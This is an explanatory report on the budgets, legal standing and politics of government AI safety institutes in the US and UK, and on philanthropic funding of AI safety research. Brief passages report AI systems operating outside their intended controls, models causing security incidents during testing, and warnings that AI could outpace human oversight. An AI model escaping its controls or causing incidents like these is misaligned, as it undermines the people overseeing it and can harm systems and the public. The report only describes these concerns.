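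Reich thinks he was about the fifth person to join. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, started on the same day, and by the summer the team had 20 to 25 people. The institute's duties grew faster than its budget. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In October, a presidential memorandum on national security assigned it more work (Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*).

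For fiscal 2025, the administration requested an extra $47.7 million for AI work at NIST, including the institute. House Republicans instead sought to cut NIST's overall budget by 6%, and Locascio warned that without additional funding for the institute it would be "very, very tough moving forward." Neither proposal passed before the election, and Congress never approved the increase. Congress passed a stopgap in September 2024, and in March 2025 it extended the 2024 funding structure to the end of that September, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025).

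### Protections on the eve of the US election

Other governments also founded institutes, with varied funding and structures. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, which opened a week after the US election. The EU gave the role to its AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The office started with €46.5 million that the European Commission had moved from existing budgets. Singapore used a center for digital trust that it had set up in 2022 with S$50 million. Japan placed its institute in a government technology agency, and France gave the work to two national research and testing bodies. The Centre for Future Generations could not determine the budget of either country's institute.

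In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) criticized the US for announcing less money than the UK, the EU, Canada or Singapore. The center, an advocacy group that wanted a bigger US institute, conceded that the US looked "middling at best" once the totals were spread over the years they covered. Canada's C$50 million comes to around US$7 million a year, which is less than the US ceiling. The US fell short more in how long its funding lasted than in how much it provided.

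On the day of the election, 5 November 2024, the main bodies stood as follows.

| Body | Legal basis | Money | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Ministers' decision | Current-year budget, plus a conditional promise to the end of the decade | A statute, and independence from its department |
| US center | Commerce Department decision, linked to an executive order | Stopgap at the 2024 rate, expiring 20 December 2024 | A statute, a multi-year budget and a guaranteed minimum |
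| Canadian institute | Government program, not yet open | C$50 million over five years | A statute and a track record |
| EU AI Office | Duties under the AI Act | €46.5 million to start | A published plan for later funding |

The EU office had by far the best legal protection, since a founding statute makes a body hard to close, but it was the slowest to start. More than 100 days after its launch, it still had no chief scientist and no head for its AI safety unit. The US center had hired Christiano within 74 days of naming its leadership.

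The US center had political support. Brookings notes that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who led the House task force on AI, had tried with colleagues in 2024 to establish and fund the center by law. Congress did not pass the measure before the election. The AI companies also had reasons to want the center to continue. Reich explained that a company whose model has been through government tests can say it did not rely only on its own testing, which may help the company if something later goes wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported that the center still had backers in both parties six weeks after the election.

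However, Donald Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's executive order. The center's supporters in Congress could not stop him, and they had no statute to cite when a new commerce secretary decided the center's purpose.

### A joint program with the National Science Foundation

Outside money also reached a public body through a more formal arrangement than lending staff. In early 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, joined Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in offering $20 million for research on "safe learning-enabled systems." These are machines that learn from data and need to stay safe in conditions their designers did not foresee. The NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, that October and took another round of applications early in 2024.

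The NSF ran the competition and its reviewers judged the proposals, much as in other NSF programs, while the private partners contributed part of the money. This let Open Philanthropy, which was short of grantmaking staff in 2023, support university research without investigating each applicant itself. Professors who would never have applied to a foundation linked to effective altruism could apply to the NSF, which most of them already knew.

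A program like this spreads the risk only while both partners want to continue. The NSF could decline to continue because of its appropriation or priorities, and Good Ventures could decline for any reason. The program consisted of two competitions with a fixed sum, and researchers who won awards had no assurance of finding a similar program when their grants ended.

### Philanthropy after FTX

By early 2024 Open Philanthropy's assets had recovered about half of what they lost in 2022. Its spending on AI safety research recovered more slowly than that would suggest, and lack of money was not the main reason. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that its staff were slow to act on the view that more capable models had made technical safety research more valuable, and that they were still "playing catch-up" in 2025.

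Some smaller donors moved sooner. Coefficient Giving credits the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund that makes its own grants, with supporting technical work before Open Philanthropy expanded in that area. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, also ran its own funds. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's longest-standing donors, reported funding grants worth $44 million in 2023 and $51 million in 2024, mostly to reduce risks to humanity's survival.

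Tallinn had also pledged to give, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at that year's lowest price. This put his minimum at about $24 million in 2023 and $42 million in 2024, and he gave more than that in both years. Anyone could check whether he had kept the pledge, unlike the British government's promise to its institute. But a crash in the crypto market would have automatically cut the minimum.

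None of these donors came close to Good Ventures in size. Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures account for a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, but doesn't give a percentage. It also estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies a rough total of $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. Reich illustrated this concentration informally in his talk when he asked whether his host, the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, had Open Philanthropy funding. Told that it did, he said this was "a good bet" with such organizations.

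Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If an organization will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. If its limit is a third, each outside dollar lets it accept another 50 cents. Coefficient Giving presents this to new donors as a kind of matching, which it is, but it also works in reverse. If an organization with a limit of one half loses $1 million from a smaller donor, it has to turn away $1 million from Good Ventures or exceed its limit, and most would probably exceed it for a while.

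### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and would pause expansion into new causes. It expected to keep increasing its giving in the remaining areas, and told Open Philanthropy that it had no plans to leave any of its main focus areas, including AI safety.

The narrowing came from a change in priorities, not a loss of wealth. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for grants because its assets had fallen by about half. In June 2024 the assets were growing again, Meta shares were trading above their 2021 peak, and total giving was due to rise. But the donors had become less willing to answer for so many kinds of grant. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote that being such a disproportionately large funder took up Good Ventures'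 time and energy, and that staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might draw on its limited "bandwidth." A controversial $200,000 grant can take up more of a donor's attention than an uncontroversial $20 million one, so even a very rich foundation may turn down the smaller grant.

Open Philanthropy recommended over $750 million in grants in 2023, and 5% of that is about $38 million a year across all causes, although Good Ventures did not supply the whole total. A reduction of that size would hardly show in a chart of the field's annual spending, but it fell entirely on a few groups, and an organization that depended on Good Ventures could lose most of its income.

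The exits affected several causes outside AI, including wild animal and invertebrate welfare. Closer to AI safety, Berger gave the example of research into whether digital minds could have moral status, which Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore but Good Ventures did not intend to fund. Parts of the rationalist community, a network interested in clear reasoning and the risks of AI, also lost support. The most visible case was Lightcone Infrastructure, which had spent much of 2023 recovering from FTX's collapse. At the end of November 2024, unable to rely on Good Ventures, it asked the public for about $3 million to cover the next year.

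Coefficient Giving says that some conservative groups working on AI policy also fell outside Good Ventures' scope, and that the boundaries of that scope have shifted gradually. Shifting boundaries are harder for an organization to plan around than a fixed rule that excludes it, because they may move before its next renewal.

Berger said that Open Philanthropy had told the affected grantees before the public announcement, and apologized to them for the "negative surprise." Good Ventures published neither a list of grantees nor a timetable, so the length of notice is hard to measure, though it was certainly better than what FTX's grantees got. The affected grantees lost renewals, but Good Ventures was solvent, there is no sign that it left signed grants unpaid, and no bankruptcy estate sought to recover past grants.

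Berger concluded that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk," especially in work on global catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy began spending more effort advising other donors. By October 2025 its partnerships team was advising more than 20 people who gave significant amounts to AI safety and security. That year Longview and two other funders offered grants and fellowships for research on digital sentience, covering some of what Good Ventures would not fund.

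Other gaps remained more than a year after the exits. Coefficient Giving was still telling donors that it sometimes found outstanding projects that Good Ventures had declined, and that its recommendations to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors, so it may have overstated the multiple. It is still plausible that its recommendations were more cost-effective, because a large funder that leaves an area for reasons unrelated to quality passes up good projects.

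Replacing the money was also harder for policy groups than for laboratories, because a policy group's credibility depends partly on who funds it. Coefficient Giving argues that right-of-center groups do best with identifiably right-of-center funders, and groups working on European policy with European ones. A grant from a Republican donor might therefore have been worth more to a conservative think tank than the Good Ventures grant it could not get, provided it could find such a donor before its savings ran out.

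## 2025–2026: The US center keeps its budget line but loses its name, leaders and publications

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office in January 2025. The US center survived because the Commerce Department had created it by a separate decision, but its leaders left. Laurie Locascio had left NIST at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private standards body. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, announced in early February that she was leaving too. The administration left the center's staff out of that month's AI summit in Paris.

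### The forecast of 497 dismissals

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, roughly one in seven of its employees. They included 74 postdocs and well over half the staff of the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and research. The administration was targeting people on probation, typically those in their first year, which included most of the center's staff. Axios described the center as "gutted," and Meyer thought the cuts might end it.

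NIST then dismissed 73 people, about 15% of the number in the forecast. Axios confirmed that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. The center's researchers therefore kept their jobs in that round, although the center may have lost some administrative or policy staff. It is unclear why NIST dismissed fewer people than forecast. The Senate had confirmed Howard Lutnick as commerce secretary the day before the forecast appeared. At his hearing, he had praised NIST's AI expertise and said he wanted the world to follow American AI standards. That gave him a reason to protect the center, but there is no direct evidence that he did.

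NIST as a whole still lost nearly as many people as the forecast had suggested. About 420 had left by May, apparently most of them through buyouts and early retirement. The method mattered a great deal for the center, because dismissing everyone on probation would have removed most of its team at once. Employees can choose whether to take a buyout, and early retirement mainly attracts people with long service, of whom an institute founded in late 2023 had few.

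### A new name and a new mission

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The center stayed inside NIST and continued to test models, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. It would also keep making voluntary agreements with AI developers.

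Lutnick also gave the center the new job of representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments." Under Kelly, the center had worked with allied governments on common rules for companies and had taken an interest in watermarks that distinguish synthetic images and text from real ones, but those priorities faded. The administration's AI Action Plan, published a month later, recommended more tasks for the center, including monitoring foreign models and bringing AI experts into government, but did not make them legally binding.

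This change of mission was fairly mild for anyone mainly worried about AI-assisted weapons or hacking. The center still tested for the same dangers and published its findings. In September 2025 it published an evaluation describing security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It published another evaluation, of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

### Two directors and an acting one

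The center's leadership became much less stable in 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months.

A Commerce official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be interim, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). That makes the resignation look less like a crisis, but it also means the department had no long-term leader in place after firing the first one. Officials expected to name a new director within weeks, but by 8 November they had not, and Arvind Raman was still acting director. He was also running NIST, which had gone about 16 months without a Senate-confirmed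 director before he took over in May.

A center this small can continue testing without a permanent head, but it has more trouble recruiting people who could earn far more at an AI company and resisting instructions from more powerful parts of government.

### The end of published test results

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. The order required the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center because of national security concerns.

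Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its test results. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA had expertise the center lacked and that adversaries might exploit advanced models. But he asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that open results help other researchers and that the center's DeepSeek reports had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

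Some secrecy is defensible. A detailed account of how a new model breaks into a particular kind of system could help an attacker, and the test may be more useful if only defenders see it. This argument is much weaker for the DeepSeek reports, because anyone could already download those models, and businesses need to see warnings about their flaws to act on them.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but in November the center was still not publishing its research. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* describes several safeguards that Congress attached to the 2026 money. Agencies had to give 45 days' notice of layoffs and could not cut or divert money from listed programs without the appropriations committees' approval. The funding law offered no remedy for an order to stop publishing, because such an order involves no layoffs and moves no money.

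Even the financial safeguards were imperfect. Agencies had to send Congress a spending plan within 45 days of the law's enactment, or by about 9 March for NIST, but the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan in late March.

By November the center also had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, so the name gives little indication of what the center tests.

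### Flat appropriations and an expiring loan

Congress treated the center more consistently than the administration did. For fiscal 2026 it again provided "up to $10 million" for the center, the same ceiling as in 2024. It also required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, but set no minimum for the center itself.

NIST puts the center's current funding at $11 million, slightly above the ceiling, presumably because it counts some money from elsewhere in its budget. The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. The loan predated the June 2025 renaming and covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress counts half of it toward 2026, which gives the center a working budget of about $15 million that year.

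The loan period ended in September 2026. If nothing replaces the loan, the center's funding will fall by roughly a third in fiscal 2027, from about $15 million to $10 million or $11 million, even if Congress repeats its appropriation. That would be the largest yearly drop in the center's short history, and it would not appear in a table of appropriations. NIST could reduce the cut by moving money from its main research account, much of which is flexible.

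### The 2027 request: more for the center, less for NIST

The administration's 2027 budget request would more than make up for the loan, raising the center's budget from $11 million to either $27 million or $28 million, depending on the source. The request adds $17 million to NIST's AI work. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) divides that into $16.053 million to expand the center and $0.947 million in adjustments to the previous year's base. Adding only the expansion money to the $11 million gives the $27 million that the committee and the Institute for Progress use. NIST's budget presentation, by Szakal and a colleague, adds the whole $17 million to get $28 million.

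The request would fund 34 new AI positions, more than the center's entire staff of 20 to 25 people in the summer of 2024. About $5 million is for work that includes "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models." The administration sent the request to Congress in April, about two months before reports emerged that it had told the center to stop publishing such evaluations.

Other parts of NIST would pay for the expansion. The request cuts quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million, and reduces NIST's total by 53.8%, from $1,847 million to $854 million. Research would lose a smaller share, because $663 million of the $993 million reduction comes from dropping outside projects that members of Congress had chosen for 2026, and another $175 million from ending the program for small manufacturers. NIST's laboratories would lose about $115 million, or 14%.

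The table shows how Congress has responded to two successive requests. MeriTalk reported the 2026 House figure, which is from a subcommittee, and the 2026 Senate figure is from a Senate Appropriations Committee bill summary.

| Stage | NIST total, fiscal 2026 ($ million) | NIST total, fiscal 2027 ($ million) | NIST laboratories, fiscal 2027 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous year's law | 1,157 | 1,847 | 844 |
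| President's request | 832 | 854 | 729 |
| House bill | 1,280 | 1,300 | 725 |
| Senate bill | 1,605 | about 1,100 | Not itemized in the summary |
| Final law | 1,847 | None by early December 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

Congress rejected most of the cut to the laboratories requested for 2026. But the House committee's bill for 2027 would give them $4 million less than the president requested and $119 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The House total is higher than the request only because the committee kept the manufacturing program and added $275 million in outside projects. Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives a total of about $1.1 billion but does not show how much is for outside projects, so it is hard to tell which chamber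 would give the laboratories more.

Neither summary gives an amount for the center, which Congress normally sets in a longer explanatory statement. If the center received its full $28 million under the House bill, funding for the rest of NIST's laboratories would fall by 16%, from about $833 million to $697 million. NIST's other scientists would have good reason to resent the center's growth, and the center would be an obvious place for a future NIST director to look for savings.

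### Where the 2027 bill stands

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*). Congress then passed the stopgap that runs to 11 December, which the House cleared on 1 September (Heckman, 2026, *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its text until 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

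At the end of November, another stopgap looked like the most likely next step. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate committee, said he heard nobody talking about finishing the full-year bills and expected an extension into February or March. According to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026), the administration has reportedly suggested 31 March, and some Democrats want an earlier date.

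A stopgap to 31 March would keep the center at roughly its 2026 appropriation for half the fiscal year, with the loan gone. Even if Congress then approved the full increase, the center would have only six months to fill its new positions and spend the money. Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, into a stopgap, and Rounds said this one might contain some. The White House has sent Congress a list of the anomalies it wants, including money for missile defense and fighting wildfires. An anomaly for the center would cost little, at $17 million, and would be the quickest way to give it more money.

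### University research through the National Science Foundation

The center does its own testing, while AI research at universities gets its public funding mainly from NSF, the largest federal funder of university computer science in fiscal 2024. The president's 2027 request would cut NSF by nearly 55% and eliminate its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The House bill would cut NSF by 20% without specifying whether to keep the directorate, and the Senate bill would keep NSF's total funding about level.

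AI safety research has no line of its own in the NSF budget, so these totals do not show what would happen to it. A 55% cut would almost certainly reduce it, but a 20% cut might not if NSF protected AI at the expense of other subjects, as NIST plans to do. Congress set aside $30 million of NSF's 2026 budget for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives academics access to computing power and data. University safety researchers could benefit from it, though Congress did not create it for them.

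### Bills to make the center permanent

No statute protected the center from any of these changes. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would provide one and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities and proposed raising it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed, Roll Call reported. He also proposed, then withdrew, the removal of a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, favored a higher figure but did not want an argument over money to endanger the bill.

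The $20 million is less than the administration requested for 2027. If that figure became law and the appropriations committees treated it as a ceiling, a bill meant to strengthen the center could hold its budget below the president's request. Babin promised to work with the sponsors to "get that number right" before the bill goes further.

Other members have put the center into broader bills. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026) and the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) each include a section on it. The second, a bipartisan draft, would also override many state AI laws. Including the center in a large bill could write it into law without a separate vote, but could also delay that while Congress argues about overriding state laws.

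The center has broad outside support for a bigger budget. ARI (2026), a letter to the House appropriators organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks for more money for both NIST and the center. Its 26 signatories include the software company Workday, Carnegie Mellon University and several AI safety groups. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

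### What the center would cost

The Institute for Progress, which wants the center to grow, has published the most detailed public estimate of the center's needs. Its staff listed the tasks in the AI Action Plan, estimated how many people each would take, and checked the results against staffing at similar organizations. They estimated that a limited center would need $26 million a year to run basic tests for the most serious risks and draft simple standards, with little capacity to work with companies or other countries. A center able to do everything in the plan would need an estimated $84 million.

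Of the $84 million, about $25 million would go to developing tests and standards, $14 million to running tests and monitoring new models, $10 million to sharing the findings and working with industry, and $3.5 million to bringing in expertise. The rest would go to management, support staff, computing and outside contracts. The estimate puts the full cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for outside contracts or computing power for tests.

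These figures are rough. The institute applied one salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of support staff and understates the cost of senior researchers, and it describes $84 million as a minimum in one place and a maximum in another. The administration's 2027 request almost matches the lower estimate, so it would be about enough to run the limited version. The administration prepared that request before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how quickly models were improving at cyberattacks. The current appropriation would cover less than half the cost of the limited version.

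### Reporting to the White House

In the autumn of 2026 the administration asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited by ABC News. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The arrangement could change who sees test results first and who decides what happens to them, without changing the center's budget or its formal place in the Commerce Department.

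Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts serve the public best. The companies also have an interest in preventing political interference, because if a model later causes harm, a government test is a weaker defense when outsiders suspect that political staff edited the results.

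Others argue that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It has been a small unit several levels down in a department with many other concerns, with about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The White House also has work it could give the center. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check whether they do.

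A center could easily double in size and still be unable to publish anything the White House disliked. So far, there is more evidence of lost independence than of growth. The reports stopped in June, before the new arrangement, and had not resumed by November. The proposed increase to $27 million also came before that arrangement, so closer ties to the White House cannot explain it.

The White House could expand the center quickly without waiting for Congress. The Commerce Department could move money within NIST or draw on its Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically has tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments. Other agencies could also pay the center to run tests for them. In November the center's allocation was still $10 million a year. The president's 2028 budget request, due in February 2027, will be the first the administration has prepared since bringing the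 center closer to the White House.

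## 2025–2026: The UK institute grows under three prime ministers, and other countries' institutes

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, four months before the US center changed its name, UK technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would study serious risks such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or make child sexual abuse images. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

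Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change," and he was largely right. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the staff had focused on security from the start. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle wrote that other parts of his department dealt with bias and discrimination, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The main addition was a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would also work more closely with defense scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

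The institute's main job was still to test advanced models from any country, whether or not the public could download them. Kyle also told Parliament that harm might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with both. Researchers who study whether AI systems could escape human control therefore still had a role there. The institute's mission changed much less than that of the US center, which took on the job of opposing foreign regulation.

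### The 2025 settlement

The June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million, out of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This was a small cut in yearly funding. In October, the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published a budget of £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, enough "to maintain current operations" (DSIT 2025).

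The institute's budget falls 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, and then stays flat, so inflation would reduce its value further. At 2% inflation a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 would buy about 16% less than the 2025–26 budget did. In the same plan, the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, more than doubles from £184 million to £400 million, and the department's total research budget grows faster than inflation.

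In return, the institute got a published figure for each year to March 2030. Most day-to-day spending is set for a shorter period, but British budgets treat research as capital investment. The yearly figures made it clearly easier to plan a research program than Sunak's promise of funding to the end of the decade, which had come with a condition and no amount. In its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), CaSE, a group that campaigns for British science, welcomed the first multi-year research budget since 2022 for the same reason.

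But DSIT described the figures as a guide and said it would move money between years, reallocate underspends and reduce funding for programs that were not delivering. Its budget memorandum for 2026–27 adds that allocations may change during the year. A minister could take, say, £10 million from the institute without reopening the spending review.

### Healey's £120 million

By the autumn of 2026, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and John Healey was chancellor. On 24 October, four days before Healey's first Budget, the Treasury announced an "additional £120 million investment" in the institute as part of a larger AI package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) also treats the £120 million as extra money for an existing body.

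The £120 million appears to be new money for the institute. It equals half of the £240 million settlement, which was only meant to keep existing work going. It is less clear whether the money is new to the department. DSIT's 2025 plan itemized £55.4 billion of a £58.5 billion research budget, leaving about £3.1 billion for programs the department had not finished planning. Ministers could have taken the £120 million from that remainder without raising the total.

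The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, though the period makes a big difference to what the institute can do with the money. It did give a period for some smaller items, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that will study AI's economic effects (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). The table shows two illustrative ways of spreading the £120 million on top of the 2025 plan, starting in April 2027.

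| How the government spreads the £120 million | 2027–28 (£ million) | 2028–29 (£ million) | 2029–30 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra money | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Evenly over three years | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Evenly over two years | 120 | 120 | 60 |

If the money were spread over three years, it would raise the institute's budget by two-thirds until the end of the settlement. If it were spread over two, the budget would double for those years and then halve, a much larger yearly fall than the 9% in the 2025 plan. The institute could prepare for that fall by spending the extra money on computing and outside contracts instead of permanent staff, but it would have to know how many years the money covered before it started hiring.

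The whole Budget-day package came to more than £700 million, according to Koopman (2026) in *Budget 2026*, so the institute's £120 million was about a sixth of it. Most of the rest went to other security projects and to British technology companies. The increase is also small compared with what the companies whose models the institute tests spend. Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in the previous year, according to Reuters, and the institute's increase (about $161 million) is a little over 1% of that.

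### Why the institute has lasted

The institute has survived a change of governing party and then another change of prime minister. People usually credit its multi-year budget, its security mission, support from both main parties or recent AI incidents. These may all have helped, but they explain different events.

Labour kept the institute in 2024, a year before the multi-year budget was settled, so the budget can't be the reason. It may have helped when Burnham took over, because he inherited a published plan to 2030 and could leave it in place without making a new decision. But it can't explain why his government then added £120 million.

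The plan will be open to revision at the next spending review, due in 2027, which HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes as the occasion for setting longer-term plans. The public finances are under pressure, with debt interest forecast to average £14 billion a year more than was forecast in the spring. The government expects to meet its rule on day-to-day borrowing in 2029–30 with £15 billion to spare. An institute that costs £60 million a year is too small to affect these totals, but departments looking for savings often start with small programs that have few outside defenders.

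A security mission helps in negotiations with the Treasury. The June 2025 spending review listed the country's security first among national priorities, four months after the institute put "security" in its name. The new name probably made the institute harder to close, but the review gave it slightly less per year than it already had, while the intelligence agencies got a real-terms increase of £600 million.

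Security can also be a reason for secrecy. In June 2026, the White House restricted the US center's work on security grounds. British ministers have so far let the AI Security Institute publish its findings, including that leading open models perform about as well at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If ministers began to classify such findings, the institute's budget could keep growing while outside researchers learned less from its work.

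The institute may also have to compete with other security bodies for funding. Healey's Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. This work is similar to the institute's research on loss of control. The institute could study such behavior in tests while the unit handles real cases, but a later Treasury might question the need for both.

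There is good evidence that the institute has support across parties. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the institute was "a global asset" and that Sunak deserved credit for establishing it, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, had advised Sunak on AI. But no prime minister has yet disliked the institute, so nobody knows how well this support would protect it from one who did.

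The institute has little legal protection. Two years after Kyle promised it a statute, it was still a directorate of a government department, so a hostile minister could close it without a new law. The next general election must be held by August 2029, more than seven months before the settlement ends, so a new government could revise the last year of the plan before the institute received the money.

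The institute's parent department may also be changing. The official listing for *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave at Imperial College London in October, named the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT. A move would not necessarily reduce the institute's funding, but different ministers would decide its allocation, and different programs would compete for the same money.

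### Incidents and the letter to Burnham

AI incidents are the most convincing explanation for the growth. The institute's funding was cut slightly in June 2025 and increased by a large amount in October 2026, although it had the same name, the same security mission and a Labour government both times. Between those dates, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in testing. The UK government's *Security minister's speech to CyberUK 2026* (2026) cited the institute's own tests of the model.

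Later in the year, models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during testing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links these incidents to the pressure on governments to act. In the week before the Treasury's announcement, flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, took government sites across Europe offline. Narayan said AI tools had found 500 unknown flaws in parts of the British public sector.

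The timing fits, but the UK also had a new prime minister and chancellor, who might have spent more on the institute anyway. The same incidents did not bring the US center a larger appropriation. Incidents seem to raise funding most where a few ministers can act quickly. British ministers could announce new money within days, while the US center had to wait for Congress.

On 29 November, after the Budget, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham, who quoted the letter to the committee the next day and then published it. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), they said they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will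 work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The passages Burnham read out were about risk, and he announced no new money for the institute. He responded by proposing four principles for a G20 agreement during Britain's presidency in 2027. One was that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. If the institute had to supply some of those experts, it would need to hire more staff or move existing staff off research.

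Burnham also told the committee that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. A cut to the institute would be hard to defend while that continues. It would be easier to defend after a year or two with few attacks, or if the institute approved of a model's safeguards shortly before the model caused serious damage.

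### Public programs with company money

Taxpayers fund the institute, but it also runs a grant program with outside partners, the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems act as people intend and keeping them under control. The program started in July 2025 with £15 million from a group that included British public bodies, Canada's AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, and the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries.

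This arrangement lets the institute fund university research that its own budget might not cover. Like the National Science Foundation competition that Good Ventures helped fund, it depends on partners who have not promised to pay for another round.

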